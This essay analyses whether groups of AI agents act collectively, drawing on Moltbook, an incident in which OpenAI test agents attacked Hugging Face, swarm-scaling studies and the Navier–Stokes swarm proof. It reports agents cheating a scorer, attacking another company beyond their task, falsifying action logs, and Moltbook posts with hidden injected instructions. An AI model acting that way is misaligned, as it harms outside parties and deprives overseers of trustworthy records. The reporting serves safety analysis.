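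These tests found no shared norms or common reference points. However, Li and colleagues assumed that every participant was an AI agent. Some accounts were probably simple scripts, which cannot adapt. In Ning Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on one day and often seconds apart. A minority of agents could therefore have adapted without changing the average much. The tests also covered less than two weeks.

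Other studies give more support to the idea that agents influence one another. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that received upvotes. Researchers could easily settle the disagreement by giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts and checking whether the agents that wrote them went on to write more of the same.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human forums. For example, a few posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded over time as it does among people. But a site that shows popular posts to more readers will concentrate attention on a few posts even if no reader learns anything, so these patterns are weak evidence of a society.

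Conversation was also shallow. About 94% of the comments in Ning Li's data replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. The accounts that flooded the site with comments may explain part of that gap.

In the clearest case of agents acting together, Li and colleagues saw thousands of posts that created cryptocurrency tokens. They took this as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly when there is a reward. But the agents' owners could profit from the tokens, so they had a reason to instruct their agents to join in.

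### What became of the site

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, according to Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). Meta executive Vishal Shah said the attraction was a registry that verifies agents and ties them to human owners. OpenAI had hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February 2026.

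Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reported that the site had 2.92 million registered agents by 1 October, but only 7.3% had a verified owner. The Brazilian magazine also sampled about 24,500 posts. The ten busiest accounts wrote 6% of the sampled posts in the viral phase and 52% between June and September. The share of posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, while the share about how to build and run agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%.

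Such percentages depend heavily on the sample. Exame found references to Crustafarianism in 16.7% of early posts, whereas Ning Li found them in about 0.5%. The shift towards engineering still bears on whether agents help build better AI, because practical advice could make other agents more reliable. Researchers could test this by comparing the success rates of agents that read the site and similar agents that do not. Even a clear benefit would contribute little to AI research unless it also helped developers build better models.

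### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to isolate each one. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents discovered that others were running at the same time, and one then set up a message board.

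OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found:

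- About 1,200 agents made contact on the board.
- They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or almost 60 per agent.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they had found a way to cheat that worked for every task. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their answers as well, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

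The group was well organised. One agent divided the work into several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their work in turn. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. The agents also developed shared signals for claiming a task, vetoing a plan or stopping work. Li and colleagues had failed to find norms of this kind on Moltbook.

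METR judged that the group of agents reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An isolated agent would have had no reason to take that risk, and it could not have used the results if it failed.

The incident also bears on the dispute over whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. Defenders of the idea can point out that the agents divided the work and used each other's results. Critics who expect groupthink can point to the agents' mistake about the scorer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place the check the agents feared, so the first cheat would have worked. More than a thousand agents exchanged messages for days and spent most of their effort getting around that check.

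OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential material, although METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the redactions marked in the text. The investigators worked from the messages and about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the overall finding that the agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone ordering them to.

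### The two cases compared

| Question | Moltbook | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents act, or people through them? | Both, in unknown proportions | The agents; people set the test but did not order the contact or the attack |
| Did the group do what its members could not? | No good evidence of it | Yes, in METR's judgement |
| Did its gains accumulate? | Little sign of it in the first two weeks | Yes, for several days, through the message board |
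| Did they help to build better AI? | No evidence of it so far | No; they were trying to pass a test |

Moltbook is poor evidence for a singularity because its most famous posts came from a mixture of people, software and the site's own suggestions, and the agents seem to have had little influence on one another.

The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence of what agents can do together. Gains accumulated, since agents that joined on 10 and 11 July could start from the findings of those that had arrived on the 8th. But most activity ended within a few days, after many of the agents' runs had stopped. To contribute to an intelligence explosion, the gains would have to carry over to the next generation of models. This could happen if developers trained a new model on records of agents working well together, or if the agents had been doing AI research and developers used their results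 to build a successor.

The attack showed that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves without human managers, which removes one possible objection to an intelligence explosion. Anyone who held that objection should now think an explosion somewhat more likely. But steady progress in AI would also have eventually produced agents that can cooperate, so the likelihood ratio between a singularity and rapid but ordinary progress is close to 1. A stronger sign would be a group of agents that repeatedly improved AI models, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last.

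### Why such events matter for safety

An event can be dangerous without being a step towards a singularity. The breach at Moltbook exposed private messages, more than 6,000 email addresses and over a million login credentials, according to Mediafax. Wiz reported the vulnerability and the site fixed it. The posts were a second risk. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, whom Ning Li cites, found that 2.6% of the site's content contained hidden instructions meant to take control of agents that read it. An agent that read 100 items would encounter two or three of these on average, and an OpenClaw agent may have access to its owner's files and messages. *The Moltbook Files* also lists posts that used talk of "liberation" to persuade agents to drop their safety rules. Neither risk requires intelligent agents, and the posts are dangerous to any agent that follows the instructions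 it reads.

The attack on Hugging Face also shows that tests of single agents can understate the risk from a group. Suppose one agent in a thousand would find a way around some restriction. Testing one agent at a time would put the risk at 0.1%. Among 10,000 isolated agents, about ten would find the workaround, but if those ten could tell the rest, thousands might use it. In July a single agent set up the main message board, and about 1,200 agents used it.

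Many of the agents that joined the attack had noted in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned task. At least one refused, and an extract in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum post about the findings, shows it calling the plan malicious. Its refusal did not stop the others, so a developer cannot rely on most agents behaving well if a few can recruit the rest.

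Both cases had ordinary causes, an unsecured database and a badly isolated test, and better engineering would prevent many similar cases. But engineers can fix only the problems they know about, and OpenAI learned what its agents were doing only after the attack. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, always on a small scale. If later agents became better at this, investigators could no longer trust the records they need to reconstruct an incident.

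A commenter under the forum post also objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive conditions on the investigation while taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggests that the law should require companies to grant both after serious incidents.

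## Whether many agents together are more intelligent than one

METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached milestones together that none of them could have reached alone. Some authors expect the same effect, on a far larger scale, to cause an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that an agent swarm (many AI agents working in parallel on one task or in contact with one another) mostly does the same work as a single agent, but sooner.

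### An explosion made of groups

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who belong to a Google research team, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that intelligence has always been a property of groups. They reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it surpasses everyone.

According to Evans and colleagues, primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was, in their view, more intelligent than he was. AI agents could be the next step because they can copy themselves, divide a problem among the copies and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck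 can divide its own part in the same way. Evans and colleagues expect trillions of agents eventually to work alongside billions of people, and they want institutions for the agents with fixed roles, like those of judge and attorney in a court.

Human groups offer some evidence that many agents together are more intelligent than one, as Hanson's point about culture in his debate with Yudkowsky suggests. But the gains from culture took millennia, and people benefit from working together partly because they know different things, whereas copies of one AI model all know the same things.

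The essay's experimental evidence comes from single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it starts to write out debates between several points of view, and the team attributes part of such models' accuracy to these debates, based on its experiments. This supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it also suggests that one agent can get some of the benefit on its own.

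*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (petterhol.me), a friendly reply, objects that groups also make their members stupider. Collective intelligence produced the knowledge that AI learns from, but collective stupidity may now cancel out that intelligence. If so, crowds of agents would get no further than people have. The post offers no measurements and expresses distrust of all analogies with human society, including its own.

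Tech Jacks Solutions' *2 Million AI Agents, No Collective Intelligence* describes the Superminds Test, in which a reported 2 million agents on the forum Moltbook did no better on complex reasoning tasks than a single leading model. Those agents had joined Moltbook to post, so the result is weak evidence about a swarm that developers have trained for research.

A simpler argument assumes no special property of groups. Chan and colleagues calculate that a company could run millions of copies of a system that does a researcher's job. Whether that would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how much each extra copy adds when so many are already running.

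### Naam's reply

Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases intelligence very little. He accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but finds that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He plots measured gains alongside those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, using the improvement from one agent to ten as the unit. The measured curves are far below the assumed ones at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude below them at a billion.

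Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit his description. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents in that experiment made the work faster.

Naam's chart is much less secure at a billion agents, because it extends the curves ten-million-fold beyond 100 agents. He concedes that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that the returns may change. He says newly released Anthropic data is a natural experiment that could change his mind. The strongest evidence against his view would be a large swarm that still outperforms smaller ones after the smaller ones have had all the time they can use.

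### What repeated attempts can achieve

The simplest model of a swarm treats each agent as a separate attempt at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Chance per attempt (q) | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
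| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hundred agents will probably solve a problem that one agent solves 1% of the time, but no number of agents will solve a problem for which q, a single agent's chance of success, is zero. When q is small but above zero, a 90% chance of success takes about 2.3/q attempts, so each tenfold drop in q requires ten times as many agents. Using a better model to raise q from 0.01% to 1% helps as much as making the swarm 100 times larger.

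The formula overestimates how well a swarm of copies would do, because copies tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose q averages 1% over a set of problems, but is 2% on half of them and zero on the other half. A hundred agents would then solve 43% of the problems instead of the 63% the formula predicts, and no number of agents could solve more than half. As agents are added, the share of problems solved rises at first and then flattens, as Naam describes.

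Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. If q is 1% and there is no way to check the answers, picking one of 100 different answers at random still gives a 1% chance of being right. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Only 17% of the answers it accepts are then correct, and adding agents does not improve that share. If the checker accepts only one wrong answer in 1,000, the share rises to 91%. Swarms should therefore do best in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof. In AI research, the check is often an experiment, which uses scarce computing power.

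Agents that share their results can do much better than the formula implies. Suppose a proof has three steps, and an attempt at any one step succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that must get all three right in one attempt succeeds once in a million tries, so 100 isolated agents trying once each have a one in 10,000 chance. If a reliable checker instead confirms each step as soon as any agent finds it, and all 100 agents continue from there, they finish in about five rounds on average.

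A single agent that saves its confirmed steps would also finish, after 300 attempts on average. The group of 100 makes about 470 attempts but finishes roughly 63 times as fast. In this example, most of the new ability comes from checking and saving partial results, and the number of agents mainly determines the speed. A group could still be more capable if the work were too long to fit in one agent's working memory.

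### Work that has to happen in order

Some steps cannot start until others have finished. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, by mempko, applies Amdahl's law to this problem. If 5% of a task must be done in sequence, 10 agents complete the task 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 17 times as fast, and 10,000 agents just under 20 times as fast.

Dividing work among agents also adds the work of communicating. An agent working alone has access to its whole history, but members of a group have to compress what they know into messages. If each handover has a 5% chance of losing something essential, a task with ten handovers has about a 60% chance of avoiding any such loss.

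*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this overhead while teams of agents built web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. Beyond that size, total token use therefore grew faster than the team. The experiment does not show whether the larger teams built better applications.

Such losses lower λ, the exponent on the number of researchers in Toby Ord's model of the feedback loop. Ord estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to Understanding AI. At those values, ten times as many agents would together work three to five times as fast. Economists have found similar values for teams of people.

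### Groups against a single agent

A fair test of whether a group of agents is more capable than a single agent gives both the same resources. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports 260 such comparisons, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget for both. The study used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web browsing, software engineering and office work. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that never communicated, agents that messaged one another directly, agents under a central coordinator, and a mixture of the last two.

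| Task and type of group | Score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, central coordinator | 81% higher |
| Web browsing, direct messages | 9% higher |
| Planning in a game, least harmful type of group | 39% lower |
| Planning in a game, no communication | 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so an 81% gain would turn a score of 30% into 54%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, because different agents can examine different parts of a company's figures. In the planning task, each move limits the next, and splitting a fixed budget among several agents left each too little to follow the whole plan. Groups also struggled with tasks that required many tools.

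Agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their output, amplified errors 17.2-fold. A central coordinator reduced this to 4.4-fold by catching some mistakes before they reached the final answer.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally made results worse on tasks that a single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. As models improve, groups would therefore become less useful on any fixed task, although developers could give them harder tasks. The threshold is approximate. The researchers' statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents in 87% of held-out test cases.

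Because the budget was fixed, the study tested whether a group is a good use of a given amount of computing. A company spending millions of dollars on one problem would instead want to know whether more agents help once a single agent has stopped making progress. On 17 September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley published results on that question. Understanding AI reports that their teams of agents scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with ample time and resources, and that only a team could finish one of the tasks. The teams helped most on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way, which fits the three-step proof above. These few cases are the best evidence against the view that groups are only faster.

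Training may also have changed what groups of agents can do. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) observed that many groups relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that this would not last. OpenAI has since trained some models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Results from those earlier models may therefore understate what newer groups can do.

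### The Navier–Stokes swarm

The most famous success of a swarm so far is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it can. The fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity, unrelated to the technological one.

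According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes on his blog, the effort began on 1 September, after rumours that two of Clay's Millennium Prize problems had been solved. OpenAI assigned an unreleased model to all the unsolved ones and a few other problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents next spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then assigned roughly 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They proposed ideas, ran code and consulted stored web pages, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

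The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. On average, each agent sent about 270 messages, or about three an hour, and wrote nearly 50,000 tokens for every message it sent. The agents therefore did most of their work on their own between messages. Another 170 billion tokens went to the other problems, but OpenAI announced a solution to only one of the Millennium problems it had attempted, so the size of the swarm was evidently not enough to solve the rest.

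#### What has been checked

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, but its verdict on the proof's importance still depends on further scrutiny. Two days after the announcement, no independent mathematicians had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that the proof covers statements C and D in Clay's formulation, which allow a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The proof would win the prize on Clay's terms but would not establish that a fluid can break down without such a force.

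These checks don't show what the swarm contributed. Brown told an interviewer that he would not give "even 10%" of the credit to using many agents, and that the main reason for the success was a very powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing that model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Brown also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI has not tested this because the original effort cost millions of dollars.

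The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, solved three problems closely related to Navier–Stokes in about a month with the help of an AI model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI's proof took the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. This rough comparison suggests that a small team with a strong model can get close to solving Navier–Stokes without 10,000 agents. But the two mathematicians did not solve Navier–Stokes itself, and they brought their own expertise. Choosing the approach may have been the hardest part, so how much the swarm contributed also depends on how its agents came to choose it.

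#### What fewer agents would show

If the swarm's only advantage were speed, a smaller swarm should reach the same proof but take longer. The next table uses Ord's range for λ and assumes it holds for this model and problem.

| Number of agents | Time to the same proof | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (actual) | 3.7 days | 130 billion |
| 1,000 | 12–18 days | 41–65 billion |
| 100 | 5–13 weeks | 13–33 billion |
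| 1 | 1–6 years | 1.3–8 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could have had the proof within three weeks for at most half the tokens. A trial with 100 agents would be more informative and use even fewer tokens. If they found a proof within a few months, the large swarm had mainly saved time. If several such groups ran for much longer without progress, the extra agents in the large swarm would have contributed an ability that the smaller groups lacked. OpenAI would have to keep the published proof from the agents or choose unsolved problems of similar difficulty. Using several problems would be better in any case, because one success or failure can be luck.

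### What would count as a collective explosion

The distinction between speed and ability matters less for an intelligence explosion than for a single proof, because agents that run experiments in parallel produce a better model sooner. Brown does not expect swarms to speed up AI research 100-fold soon, but he does not rule out a threefold gain. Speed is enough if AI progress consists mostly of many routine improvements, as Favaro and Clark argue. Naam's curves are a serious objection if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, and he regards whether groups can produce them as the harder question.

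Diminishing returns to numbers do not by themselves stop the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues' estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, come from human research, so they already reflect the diminishing returns of adding people. If swarms have similar diminishing returns, as Ord's figures suggest, the estimates apply to them too. Nobody has measured λ for millions of copies, but if it were half as large as for people, r would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold of 1.

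A direct test would use hard problems that one agent fails to solve even with a very large budget. Investigators would give them to groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the same model and let each group work until it stopped making progress. If the groups solved 10%, 14%, 15% and 15% of the problems, that would be the saturation Naam expects. Results of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would show that adding agents keeps increasing the group's ability, although each equal gain would still take ten times as many agents.

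Companies might be able to run ten times as many agents for each step in the example, at least for a while. If the stock of chips keeps doubling every seven months and software efficiency every 4.5 months, the number of agents of a given ability that they can run grows tenfold in about nine months. Progress would then be steady, at one step every nine months. It would accelerate only if the agents helped build a better model or made their successors cheaper to run, so that the next step took less than nine months and the one after that even less.

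Investigators could now measure whether the gains from swarms carry over into better models. A company could randomly divide comparable AI research projects between single agents and swarms with the same total budget, then compare how much each set of results improved the next model. If the swarms' results improved it more, and the new model's swarms had a larger advantage in the following round, Evans and colleagues would have evidence for a collective explosion. A threefold gain that appeared once and did not grow would be a single trend break.
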